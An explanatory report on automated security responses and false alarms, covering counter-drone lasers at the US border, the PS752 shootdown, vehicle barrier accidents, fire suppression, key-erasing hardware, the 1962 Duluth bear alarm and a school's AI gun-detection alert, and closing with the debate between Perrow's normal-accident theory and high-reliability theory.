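About two weeks later, on February 26, the military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. The target was certainly a drone this time, but lawmakers said it belonged to CBP. The FAA closed more airspace, but the closure did not affect commercial flights.

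Senator Maria Cantwell wrote in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that CBP had not told the military it was flying drones nearby. The soldiers had no list of friendly flights. A sharper camera would not have prevented the mistake, because it would only have confirmed that the object was a drone. The guards at Y-12 had a similar problem, since they could not be sure which maintenance crews were at work.

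The FAA and the Pentagon tested the anti-drone laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in March to address the FAA's safety concerns (Ding, 2026). In April, the FAA (2026) announced that the laser, with proper controls, does not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". C4ISRNET (2026) describes the FAA's agreement with the Pentagon as a step toward regular use of laser weapons on US soil.

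That finding concerns the danger to planes, which is the FAA's responsibility. It does not show that operators will choose the right target, and a beam that posed no danger to planes would still have destroyed CBP's drone.

In June, a New Mexico congressman was still trying to make the Pentagon explain how it had coordinated with the other agencies (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

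By September, the laser was in use again. Military officials said it had shot down 11 drones in less than two weeks while drone activity at the border fell by 75 percent, according to CBS News (2026). The Pentagon had earlier counted more than 1,000 incursions a month, or about 460 in two weeks. Eleven is about 2 percent of that, so most of the drop must have another cause. Some pilots may have given up, and others may have moved to a different stretch of the border or learned to avoid detection. Two weeks is too short to tell which, and the count does not show whose drones were shot down.

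*New temporary drone restriction set for U.S.-Mexico border* (Lopez, 2026) reports that three federal departments barred unauthorized drones along the border on October 16. The ban should make drones easier to identify, because fewer harmless ones will be in the air. It doesn't affect balloons, and it helps with government drones only if the agencies tell each other where they are flying them.

### How a missile crew mistook an airliner

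Nobody was hurt in Texas, but on January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defense crew made a similar mistake with missiles and killed all 176 people on Ukraine International Airlines flight 752.

A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq. Its air defenses were on alert for American retaliation, but it did not close its airspace. The airliner, a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran at 6:12 a.m., almost an hour late, with permission from air traffic control. According to Iran's accident investigators, the crew of a Revolutionary Guards mobile missile launcher then made one error after another.

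| Step | What the crew did | The true situation |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the radar | Moved the launcher and failed to realign it properly | Its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees |
| Track | Saw an object that seemed to approach Tehran from the southwest | The airliner was climbing away from the airport |
| Identify | Classified it as a threat | It was on a normal route with its transponder on |
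| Check | Tried to report the target to a command center | The message did not get through |
| Fire | Launched a missile without approval, then a second about 30 seconds later | The rules required approval |

The radar had detected a real aircraft, but the wrong bearing made an ordinary departure look like an attack, which the crew believed because they were expecting one. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

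Bayes' rule shows how much the alert mattered. In an invented example, a missile is 20 times as likely as an airliner to produce a track that heads for the city. On an ordinary morning, the odds of a missile might start at one to a million, and the track would raise them only to one to 50,000. If the crew believes an attack has begun, the odds might start at one to ten, and the same track would raise them to two to one in favor of a missile.

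The guards at Y-12 missed real intruders because they expected the alarm to have a harmless cause, while the Iranian crew expected an attack and mistook an airliner for one. A second source of information could have corrected either mistake. Other airliners had left Tehran safely that morning, and a list of departures would have shown the crew that another was on its way.

The launcher had a human in the loop because a person made the decision to fire. The rules also required a second person's approval, but the operator could fire without it. A designer could make the weapon unable to fire without that approval. A lost connection would then also prevent it from firing, as the US standard for remote guns requires.

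The reliability of Iran's account is disputed. Iran denied for three days that it had shot the plane down. In 2021, a Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it criticized Iran for not explaining why the crew made these errors and blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open. That same year, an Ontario court ruled that the missile launches were probably intentional, in a case that Iran did not contest. The technical sequence comes mainly from Iran's investigators, so outsiders have not been able to confirm every step.

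### What the military is fielding

The US Air Force is making drone defense a full-time job, with a new career field that should be operational within two years (Campbell, 2026, *Air Force to create new career field to defend bases from drones*). General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said base defense had been a "side hustle". The service has already tested units of roughly 20 people, who train for about three weeks. It has not said which weapons the new specialists will use.

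Some of the equipment is simple, such as shotguns. A security squadron has practiced with them against simulated drones and planned to qualify about 210 people to use them, along with a computerized sight. The sight tracks a moving drone and helps the shooter aim, but the shooter still has to identify the drone. A shotgun has a short range, so its pellets endanger fewer people than a rifle bullet would, but the drone has to be close before anyone can hit it.

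Other software is meant to help identify drones. On December 4, 2026, Vincent reported that the Air Force would spend up to $2 million more through early 2028 on a prototype from the Washington startup Base Operations. The prototype compares drone detections from different bases, looks for similar flight patterns, and advises whether a sighting needs a closer look or "can be set aside".

It would replace a slow process in which service members have been logging sightings in spreadsheets. One command used to wait two months for an outside agency to analyze its data, and the result was out of date when it arrived. Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's transport and tanker planes, wants to know whether each drone pilot is "careless, clueless, or criminal".

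Comparing sightings across bases could reveal a pattern that staff at any one base would miss, such as the same unusual flight path at three sites in a week. But the analysis depends on the accuracy of those sightings. A bright star appears in nearly the same place at nearly the same time on successive nights, so if guards log it as a drone, the software may find a convincing pattern. Like any alarm filter, the software could also dismiss a real threat without anyone noticing. The published claims come from the company's chief executive and include no error rates.

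### Interceptors for data centers

Drone strikes on data centers in the Middle East have created a market for defenses, and the San Francisco startup Impact Drones wants to sell interceptors to it. Y Combinator (2026), which invested in the company, lists two employees.

Impact Drones is preparing autonomous interceptor drones to protect data centers, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). The interceptors are stored at the site in sealed, unattended boxes. When sensors identify a threat, one launches automatically through the lid of its box and rams the target. It navigates by camera, so jamming satellite signals should not stop it. The smaller model, Hunter, has four propellers and is meant for slow, low-flying drones. A jet-powered model called Sable, still in development in August, is designed to fly at 825 kilometers an hour.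 Customers would pay a subscription that covers equipment, replacements and monitoring.

The company planned its first pilot deployments for the third quarter of 2026. EDR Magazine reports its claim that Hunter's hardware is based on designs proven in combat in Ukraine. If true, that would be evidence that the interceptor can hit an attack drone in a war zone, where few civilian aircraft fly. But police helicopters, air ambulances and delivery drones fly over a data center near a city, and Hunter would be fast enough to catch any of them.

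Even if the interceptor launches automatically, a person watching from elsewhere might still have to approve the final approach, or might only be able to call the interceptor back. At the speeds in the earlier example, a supervisor who can only call it back would have at most 12 seconds to do so between launch and impact. A buyer should ask which arrangement the company uses, what the interceptor does if it loses its link or misses, and how often the sensors mistake a harmless aircraft for a threat.

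Impact Drones would have trouble selling the service in the United States today. According to a press notice quoted in the forum thread *GBAD*, the company will start overseas while US counter-drone law evolves.

### Who may stop a drone

US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company that shoots one down, even over its own roof, may commit a serious federal crime. Jamming is also illegal for private companies, because it interferes with licensed radio users. Congress has exempted certain government bodies.

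| Site | Who may stop a drone there |
|---|---|
| Missile field | The military |
| Nuclear weapons plant | Energy Department personnel and contractors whom the department authorizes |
| Commercial reactor, private laboratory or data center | Homeland Security or Justice Department officers in certain cases, and trained state or local police, but not the site's own guards |

Federal agencies that use these powers must coordinate with the FAA. Congress gave state and local police their powers only in December 2025, in the annual defense law, and required the Justice and Homeland Security departments to write rules for training and certification. In her letter three months later, Cantwell questioned whether the federal government was ready to work with local police on drone defense when its own agencies had just failed to coordinate in Texas.

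A private site can still do a lot without interfering with the drone. It can watch for drones with cameras and radar. Equipment that intercepts a drone's signals may raise problems under wiretapping law. The site can also call the police, move people indoors, send guards to look for the pilot, who is often nearby, and put a stronger roof over its most important equipment.

Calling the police will rarely stop a drone attack in progress. The drone in the earlier example covers two kilometers in 100 seconds, while the federal target is for guards or police to reach a laboratory with the most dangerous pathogens within 15 minutes. Unless trained officers with the right equipment are already posted at the site, the new powers will mainly help against drones that hover for a long time or keep coming back.

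## Doors, barriers and shut-off systems that act by themselves

A private site can lock its doors, block its driveway, flood a burning room with water or gas, and erase the keys to its own data, although it may not jam or shoot down a drone. The permitted responses don't use weapons, but each can injure people or destroy what it is supposed to protect.

| Response | What triggers it | What it does | If the trigger is wrong | How people reverse it |
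|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | A badge, an alarm or a power cut | Locks or releases the door | Traps staff or lets an intruder in | Push bar, key or manual release |
| Vehicle barrier | Usually a guard's button | Raises a steel plate or net in the road | Hits a harmless driver | Guard lowers it, once the car is clear |
| Fire suppression | Smoke or heat | Releases water or gas | Ruins equipment, and some gases suffocate people | Staff close the valve or air the room, then replace what was damaged |
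| Tamper response | An opened case, odd temperature or voltage, or wrong codes | Erases keys or disables the device | Owner loses data or the device | Backup keys or factory repair, if the design allows either |

### Doors that must also let people out

A door that keeps intruders out also has to let staff escape a fire. A "fail-safe" lock unlocks when its power fails, while a "fail-secure" lock stays locked. Many buildings avoid the conflict by requiring a badge to enter but fitting the inside of the door with a handle or push bar that releases the latch mechanically, with or without power.

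Magnetic locks have no latch and hold only while current flows. Building codes generally require them to release when the fire alarm sounds, so a false fire alarm can unlock doors that the security plan relies on. At Nahal Oz, a power failure released the locks during an attack. US codes allow a delay at some exits. The door sounds an alarm when someone pushes it and opens 15 seconds later, or immediately if there is a fire alarm or a power cut. The delay may help guards catch a thief on the way out.

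At a BSL-4 laboratory, a person who leaves in a hurry may carry a pathogen out. Staff in protective suits therefore exit through a chemical shower with a door at each end, and an interlock keeps one door shut while the other is open. Inflatable seals close the gaps around the doors, and fans keep the air pressure lower inside the laboratory than outside so that air flows inward. US biosafety guidance calls for emergency power for the exit controls and door seals. It also calls for a backup way to disinfect suits, such as a gravity-fed tank, so that a broken shower does not trap anyone.

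Several of these systems failed together at the CDC in Atlanta in February 2009. *Newly disclosed CDC biolab failures 'like a screenplay for a disaster movie'*, a USA TODAY investigation published by the Dayton Daily News, describes how four scientists stepped into the shower but it would not start. The seal around the exit door deflated until they could see light through the gap. They held that door shut and started an emergency chemical deluge, but the door behind them, to the laboratory, kept bursting open. Building engineers then ran the shower by hand, and the scientists got out.

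The CDC traced the failures to a software error in the laboratory's operating system, fixed it the same day and added alarms to alert engineers. It said the failures had never posed a risk because work with live agents had not yet begun. But the scientists had just finished an inventory of a freezer that probably held Ebola and smallpox viruses. Richard Ebright, a biosafety expert at Rutgers University, called it a major incident. The CDC is probably right that the danger that day was small, but the same error would have been far more serious once experiments started. The finding is the agency's own, and internal emails show that some staff wanted to avoid reporting the failure to the federal laboratory regulators, who work in another part of the CDC.

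Manual controls got the scientists out, but manual controls can also fail. In 2008, a door on one of the building's autoclaves, which sterilize contaminated items, opened unexpectedly and may have exposed a repair worker. Builders had installed the machine backwards, which reversed the manual override controls for its doors. The year before, the backup generators did not start during an hour-long outage, according to IRE's *Incident at CDC lab shines light on safety concerns* (2008). A separate ventilation fault in 2007 pulled potentially contaminated air into a clean hallway, and the CDC afterwards sealed a laboratory door with duct tape. Nine workers were tested for Q fever, a bacterial disease, and none was infected.

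Locks can also fail because of how people use them. Security Magazine quotes an internal message about two unsecured doors at a CDC laboratory. The message called such lapses "a common failure point". The CDC replied that other layers of security would have kept unauthorized people away from the germs.

### Barriers in the road

An active vehicle barrier is a plate, net or set of posts that rises to stop a car or truck. The Department of Defense's criteria for choosing barriers, *UFC 4-022-02* (2009), warns that these barriers can kill or seriously injure people if an operator's mistake or a malfunction sets them off.

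The US military forbids barriers from rising automatically when a radar or road sensor detects a speeding car. *UFC 4-022-01* (2017), the Department of Defense's design rule for base entrances, allows sensors to warn guards, but only a guard may trigger an emergency activation, because barriers are dangerous and sensors raise false alarms. The earlier edition, *UFC 4-022-01* (2005), adds that a guard has a chance to distinguish confused, inattentive or drunk drivers from terrorists. *Introduction to Perimeter Security* (Lynch and Heup, 2024), a Navy briefing, lists the 2017 rule as current, with an update in progress.

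When a guard has to trigger a vehicle barrier, the 2017 rule in most cases allows at least three seconds for the guard to react, four for warning signals and two for the barrier to rise. A car traveling at 60 miles an hour covers about 790 feet in those nine seconds, so the barrier has to be a long way past the guard, and other drivers may be on the road between them.

In May 2012, a man who seemed lost drove past the turnaround at Redstone Arsenal, an Army base in Alabama, at 10 to 15 miles an hour. A guard pressed the emergency button without first checking the outbound side. Army design standards required a single button that closed every lane, so nets rose across both the inbound and outbound lanes. A NASA engineer on her way out hit one and was seriously injured.

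A similar accident happened at F.E. Warren Air Force Base, a missile base, in November 2022. A driver went through a gate without stopping, and guards raised the barrier. An airman from the missile maintenance squadron, driving ahead of the gate runner, hit the barrier and suffered minor injuries. The base later determined that the gate runner was not hostile (*Follow up to Gate Runner at F.E. Warren*, 2022). The radio station KGAB reported that the base was investigating whether the barrier had worked correctly.

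In both cases a guard had reason to stop someone, but the barrier hit someone else. Barriers can also hit drivers whom guards have just cleared to enter. The Department of Energy's *April 7, 2005 South Gate Active Vehicle Barrier Incident* (2005) investigates such an accident at the department's complex in Germantown, Maryland. A guard checked a mail driver's badge, waved the van forward and pressed the button to lower the barrier. The van hit the barrier, which was still partly raised, and the driver's head struck the steering wheel and was slightly cut.

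Investigators concluded that the barrier had operated as configured, although an early safety bulletin from the Department of Energy (2005) described it as having "inadvertently activated". The barrier took four to six seconds to open and was 33 feet beyond the guard booth, a distance a van averaging seven miles an hour covers in about three seconds. The guard should have waited for the barrier to open fully before waving the driver on.

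Metal-detecting loops in the road were supposed to stop the barrier when a vehicle came near, but none of the loops at that gate worked. A switch for the first set was in the wrong position, and nobody had connected the second set, which the site added after an accident in September 2004. The monthly maintenance checklist did not include the loops, so inspections missed both faults.

Two months later there was another crash at the site's other gate, even though the loops there were working. An officer thought the barrier was up and meant to lower it for a car with a child in the back. It was already down, and the officer pressed the wrong button and raised it. The loops detected the car and stopped the barrier about halfway up, where the car hit it. The airbags went off and the driver injured a wrist and chin, but the child was not visibly hurt. The loops were designed to stop a moving barrier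 where it is, which helps if a car is already on top of it but not if the car is a few feet away.

Germantown recorded 12 incidents involving vehicles and barriers between October 2003 and the April 2005 accident, about one every six weeks. At the south gate, the buttons for the different barriers looked identical and had no labels, and the officers on duty had received one hour of training. The manufacturer had recommended a traffic safety review before installation, but nobody carried one out.

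The 2017 military rule requires sensors that prevent a barrier from starting to rise under a vehicle. Two weeks before the rule was published, Hilltop Times' *Anti-Vehicle Deterrent System awareness* (2017) warned drivers at Hill Air Force Base in Utah that the barriers there would not stop once engaged, even with people or vehicles on them.

These accidents don't show how often barriers injure people, because there seems to be no public count for all US bases. Barriers may also be safer than what they replaced. Before March Air Reserve Base in California installed them, its sentries had instructions to shoot into the vehicles of gate runners they judged to be a threat, according to an Air Force account of the new system. But barriers can still kill drivers. Law Officer's *Three killed after car crashes through gate and into barrier* (2019) reports that a car smashed through a gate at Robins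 Air Force Base in Georgia in October 2019 and hit a barrier, killing the three men inside.

Lowering a barrier after a mistake is usually simple. At Germantown, someone ended an emergency activation by resetting the system with a key. Freeing a trapped vehicle takes longer, and workers needed a hydraulic jack to remove the mail van. The military's criteria also call for backup power or a manual override, and for planners to decide beforehand whether a failed barrier should stay open or closed.

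### Water and gas

Fire suppression can cause damage even when there is a real fire. After Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, AWS said the strikes had in some cases "required fire suppression activities that resulted in additional water damage", according to Fortune (2026).

That statement does not establish that automatic sprinklers went off, because some or all of the water may have come from firefighters. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* carries a Reuters report that the strikes "triggered" fire suppression activity, which does not settle the question either. Capacity's *AWS UAE data centre hit by flying debris amid regional attacks* (2026) reports that the fire department shut off power to one site, including its generators, while it put out the fire. Backup generators,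 which protect a data center when the grid fails, do not help when firefighters need the electricity off to work safely.

Many data centers reduce the risk of accidental flooding with "pre-action" sprinklers. A valve keeps water out of the pipes until a detector senses smoke or heat, and even then water comes out only where heat has opened a sprinkler head. A leaking pipe or a faulty detector alone therefore doesn't soak the servers. An explosion can still cause flooding if it breaks a pipe and fills the room with smoke or dust that sets off the detector. Closing the valve stops the water, but the operator still has to dry, test or replace the equipment.

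Gas fire-suppression systems avoid water damage but have other risks. In 2016, the noise from a test of a gas system at an ING bank data center in Bucharest damaged hard drives and interrupted the bank's services for hours. The concentration of carbon dioxide that puts out a fire is also high enough to kill people by suffocation. In July 1998, although there was no fire, a carbon dioxide system discharged without warning at what is now Idaho National Laboratory while workers were switching off electrical circuits for maintenance. One worker died and several others were seriously injured.

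A warning period before the gas is released gives people time to leave or press an abort button. It also lets a real fire grow, so a room with expensive hardware and no people might reasonably have a shorter delay than one where technicians work. The system then needs a reliable way to detect whether the room is empty.

### Devices that erase their own keys

A hardware security module is a sealed device that stores cryptographic keys, the secret numbers that unlock encrypted data. Some modules have a mesh of fine wires around the circuits. Drilling or opening the case breaks or shorts a wire, and the module erases its keys at once. Encrypted data stored elsewhere is unreadable without the keys, so erasing a few hundred bits can make a warehouse full of disks unusable.

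The US standard for these modules, FIPS 140, has four security levels. At the higher levels, a module must erase its keys when someone opens a cover. At the highest, it must also detect attempts to get in from any direction and guard against abnormal temperatures and voltages, which attackers can use to make a circuit malfunction.

A technician who opens the wrong cover (a nuisance alarm) or a broken sensor (a false alarm) can erase the keys. Some IBM cryptographic cards also become permanently unusable if their backup batteries run out, because they cannot monitor for tampering without power. Careful owners keep copies of the keys to load into a replacement, since without copies the data is lost. The copies are often split among several people so that no one person can use them.

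In the early 1960s, the United States began to fit some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after a limited number of wrong codes. According to public accounts, specialists must then service it before it can work again. The details are secret, but if a lock had a six-digit code and allowed five attempts, someone guessing would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of opening it. A legitimate crew that had received the wrong code would also be locked out after five attempts.

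People may weaken a lock because they fear being locked out. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command kept the missiles' unlock codes at eight zeros until the 1970s because it worried that codes would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

Some researchers want AI chips to have a similar response. One group of proposals, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would enclose the chip with a security processor that enforces agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Opening the enclosure to get around the rules would erase the keys the chip needs to operate or disable the chip permanently. This could also protect model weights, provided they were encrypted whenever they left the enclosure.

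The cost of mistakes depends on what the response destroys. If an operator has 100,000 chips that cost $30,000 each, and one in 1,000 triggers wrongly each year, there will be 100 wrong triggers a year. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Case | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each wrong trigger destroys the chip | 100 × $30,000 | $3 million |
| Each erases keys, and a technician restores them for $500 | 100 × $500 | $50,000 |
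| Each also stops a training run on all the chips for half an hour, at $2 per chip-hour | 100 × 0.5 × 100,000 × $2 | $10 million |
| A shared fault has a 1 percent chance each year of destroying every chip | 0.01 × 100,000 × $30,000 | $30 million |

Interrupted work can cost more than the lost hardware, because one chip's failure may leave thousands of others idle. The shared fault costs the most, and its average cost understates how bad a single event would be. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, but in the other year the operator loses $3 billion of chips at once. A faulty software update could cause this, as could a cooling failure that pushed every chip past its temperature limit. The risk would remain undetected even if the false-trigger rate measured on individual chips were low.

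Erasing keys is therefore a much safer first response than destroying the chip, because a technician can inspect the device and restore it. A thief can't get the chip running again without the same service. But if the fleet has one real tampering attempt and 100 false triggers a year, only about one in 101 chips brought in for new keys will have been attacked. Technicians who see so many harmless cases may start to restore keys without a proper inspection, much as the guards at Y-12 stopped believing their alarms.

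## How a misidentified intruder can lead to a wider crisis

When sites share their alarms, a mistake at one can set armed forces moving at another, whereas a barrier that rises at the wrong moment does damage only at its own site. A shared alarm had this effect on October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

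### Duluth and Volk Field

Around midnight, a guard at an air defense base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence and shot at it. The figure was a bear. The guard's sabotage alarm also went off at other bases in the region. Someone had wired the alarm wrongly at Volk Field in Wisconsin, so instead of a sabotage warning, pilots there heard the klaxon that meant a Soviet attack and ordered them to take off. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, found the incident in declassified documents and described it in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) retells it using an interview with him.

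The pilots ran to their F-106 interceptors, which carried nuclear weapons designed to destroy whole formations of Soviet bombers, and started the engines. They had no reason to suspect an exercise, because the Air Force held no practice alerts at that level of readiness. A commander called Duluth for confirmation, learned what had really happened, then drove onto the runway with lights flashing and stopped the planes.

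The evidence is better for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A guard shot at a figure on the fence | Good: Sagan found accounts from that day, and nobody disputes it |
| The figure was a bear | Weak: accounts differ on how anyone knew |
| The alarm reached other bases | Good, though later accounts mostly repeat Sagan |
| Volk Field's pilots got the wrong alarm | Good: a pilot's memory fits Sagan's account |
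| The planes carried nuclear weapons | Good: Sagan and the pilot agree |
| An officer stopped the planes | Fairly good: the details vary |

The many retellings add little evidence, because nearly all of them come from Sagan. The exception is Dan Barry, a pilot who waited on the tarmac at Volk Field that night and spoke to the La Crosse Tribune in 2009. He said "we'd never flown with a nuke on board" and remembered almost expecting to see incoming missiles. He was recalling events from 47 years earlier, and as a pilot in Wisconsin he could not have known what was on a fence in Minnesota.

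Sagan says the figure was a bear. According to MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII*, the guard soon recognized the animal. But in *Did a Minnesota Bear Almost Cause World War III?*, the history blogger Beach Combing (2014) writes that the bear explanation came from a later inspection of the fence, and mentions a rumor that the figure was someone from the base sneaking back in late. The alarm would have spread the same way in either case.

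Beach Combing also corrects versions of the story in which bombers set off for Moscow. The interceptors would have stayed over North America, where the worst likely result was a nuclear weapon fired at an airliner or an American bomber. Sagan agrees that "many steps" separated the incident from all-out war, but notes that a single pilot would have controlled each weapon. The title of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's short account, *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, therefore overstates how close war was.

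### What automation does to each link

The incident had five links, and automation affects each of them differently.

| Link | In 1962 | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| A local event | A guard shot at a shape in the dark | Cameras and filters prevent many mistakes but add some of their own |
| A shared alarm | A signal set off alarms at other bases | A network reaches more sites at once, and can send a picture too |
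| A prepared response that assumes the worst | Pilots ran to armed planes | A machine can start the response without a crew |
| Little time | Pilots needed time to reach their planes and start them | The delay may shrink to seconds |
| Someone who stops it | A commander made a call and drove onto the runway | There may be nobody in a position to do this, or no time |

A good thermal camera would probably have identified the intruder at Duluth before the alarm left the base. Stopping false alarms before they spread is the strongest case for automation here. But the bad wiring at Volk Field would still have been there for the next alarm. The modern equivalent is a message that one site's software sends as "intruder" and another site's software treats as "attack". A test that checks only whether the message arrives would miss this fault, so testers have to trigger the alarm at one site and check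 which alarm sounds at the other.

The pilots' delay was also an unintended safeguard, because it gave the commander time to call Duluth while they ran to their planes and started the engines. An interceptor drone that launches itself would not leave time for such a call.

Linking sites multiplies the alarms each one receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 bases each raise one mistaken sabotage alarm every ten years. If the bases are linked, each receives two alarms a year instead of one a decade, nearly all from other bases. Suppose also that each base has a 1 percent chance of responding to another base's alarm with a wrong order. For each alarm, the chance that at least one of the other 19 bases does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17 percent. With two alarms a year, a base would issue a wrong order about once every three years somewhere in the network.

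Linking sites still makes sense, because an enemy who attacks one base may be about to attack others, and a warning could give those bases time to prepare. The danger of a false alarm depends on how much happens at the other bases before a person there checks it.

### A canceled alert at a Maryland school

An alarm can keep spreading after people have correctly dismissed it, as happened at a Baltimore County high school in 2025. The county's public schools use software from Omnilert to search video from thousands of cameras for guns. On the evening of October 20, the software flagged a possible gun while 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

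Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline from the schools' and the police department's review.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department representative reviewed it and canceled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
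| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Human review therefore worked and took about two minutes. Under the district's rules, only its safety office decides whether to call the police, and other staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". But the principal had received a picture that seemed to show a gun, and had not noticed that anyone had dealt with the alert.

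Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how that happened. According to The Baltimore Banner, 15 people received the alert, 10 of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation, which came as a separate text. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

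The alert also looked more certain as it was passed along. Omnilert's software had produced a probability, which a lawsuit over the incident puts at 90 percent. The report police had when they set out described a person with a weapon and did not mention the cancellation. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that officers doubted the alert at the scene.

The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026, according to *Omnilert* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law). *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarizes the complaint, which alleges that eight officers ran toward the boys, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. One officer allegedly thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."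 If these allegations are true, the last safeguard against escalation was that the boys stayed calm.

According to the inspector general's figures, reported in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's human reviewers filtered out 96 percent of the objects its software flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts they passed on needed a call to the police. Of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four justified calling the police. The lawsuit's claim that more than 99 percent of the alerts were false positives is overstated, because some showed replica guns or other objects worth a closer look.

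The inspector general also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as the bag. The report found no bias in the software, which detects objects and does not use race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, told The Baltimore Banner that he still believed race had played a part. He asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which nobody can determine by analyzing the software.

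A stricter threshold for alerts would increase the risk of missing a real gun. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's pistol. No court has ruled on the claim.

The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, having staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of by text, and training staff twice a year. The schools accepted the recommendations and had already retrained administrators. Sending alerts to fewer people would help most, because a principal who never receives a canceled alert can't pass it on.

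Others want alerts to reach the police faster. SOS Technologies (2026) announced a partnership to connect Omnilert's alerts to emergency responders, and the Maryland Center for School Safety (MCSS, 2025) is studying ways to report weapons to the police quickly. Speed could save lives in a shooting, but a faster link also needs an equally fast way to recall officers when an alert is cancelled. At Kenwood, an officer arrived six minutes after the principal's call. If the software had called the police itself at 7:04, officers might have arrived at about 7:10, four minutes after the cancellation.

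### Can safeguards rule out such accidents?

The police came even though every part of the Kenwood system had a backup. Supporters of two theories of accidents have long disagreed about whether good management can prevent failures like this.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, whatever their managers do. Complex means that the parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled means that one step follows another quickly, in a fixed order, with little slack. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, explains that tight coupling requires central control, so that everyone follows the prescribed steps, while complexity requires local control, so that the people on the spot can deal with surprises. Perrow thought that no organization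 could do both.

The Duluth incident fits this description well. Nobody designing a fence alarm in Minnesota would have considered the alarm wiring in Wisconsin, and once the klaxon there sounded, the pilots' next step was to take off.

High-reliability theory starts from organizations that rarely fail, though by Perrow's reasoning they should. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) draws on field research in air traffic control, on US Navy aircraft carriers and at a California electric utility. The theory's supporters reply to Perrow that these organizations combine central and local control. Leaders set the goals and rules and train everyone in them, so that whoever is closest to a danger can be trusted to act. On a carrier, even a junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists other conditions for reliability,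 including independent channels of communication, constant training, and learning from near misses.

The two sides also disagree about backups. High-reliability theorists favor them because one part can take over when another fails. Perrow's side replies that both parts may depend on the same thing. Haavik gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rocket had a backup rubber ring behind the first to seal a joint. Both rings were sensitive to the weather, and both failed during the 1986 launch.

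Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons and concluded that Perrow's fitted it better. In the Duluth case, the shared sabotage alarm was a safeguard, but without it a shooting at a fence in Minnesota could not have sent pilots in Wisconsin to their planes. Sagan's research also casts doubt on how well organizations learn from near misses. The Air Force may have fixed the wiring, but the incident stayed in classified files until Sagan asked for them, so outsiders could not learn from it.

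High-reliability theorists can fairly point out that the planes never took off because a commander checked through a separate channel and had the authority to stop them, as their theory recommends. They can also object that Perrow's theory is almost impossible to disprove, because any accident counts as confirmation and a clean record can be explained by saying that the accident has not happened yet.

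Perrow's supporters can reply that a record without accidents proves little. No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident in about 80 years. If such accidents happened at random and at a steady rate, that record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates higher than about one every 27 years. Carrier crews also launch planes constantly and learn from small errors, but nobody gets that much practice at handling a nuclear crisis. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Reliable equipment can also be unsafe. The klaxon at Volk Field caused trouble because it sounded every time it received a signal.

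The incident is evidence for high-reliability theory if training or procedure required the commander to call Duluth, but the call may have been one person's impulse, in which case the country was lucky. Racket's account leaves the reason for the call unclear.

A high-reliability theorist would add a second check to a link between two sites, while someone following Perrow would remove the link. For ordinary alarms at a single site, the high-reliability approach seems better, because guards handle alarms every day and can learn from their mistakes if someone tells them the results. For links that matter only in a crisis, removing them is safer, because nobody will have enough practice to find the faults.

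### Why a crisis makes the same alarm more dangerous

On an ordinary night, the alarm at Volk Field would probably have done little harm. Pilots might have assumed it was a drill, and Barry's remark suggests that their planes would not have carried nuclear weapons. During the crisis, pilots could not assume it was a drill, and their planes were carrying nuclear weapons. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, a history by McMullen, Volan and colleagues on the command's own staff, records that air defense units had gone to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. More American bombers than usual were also in the air, so fighters launched by mistake could have hit more friendly planes.

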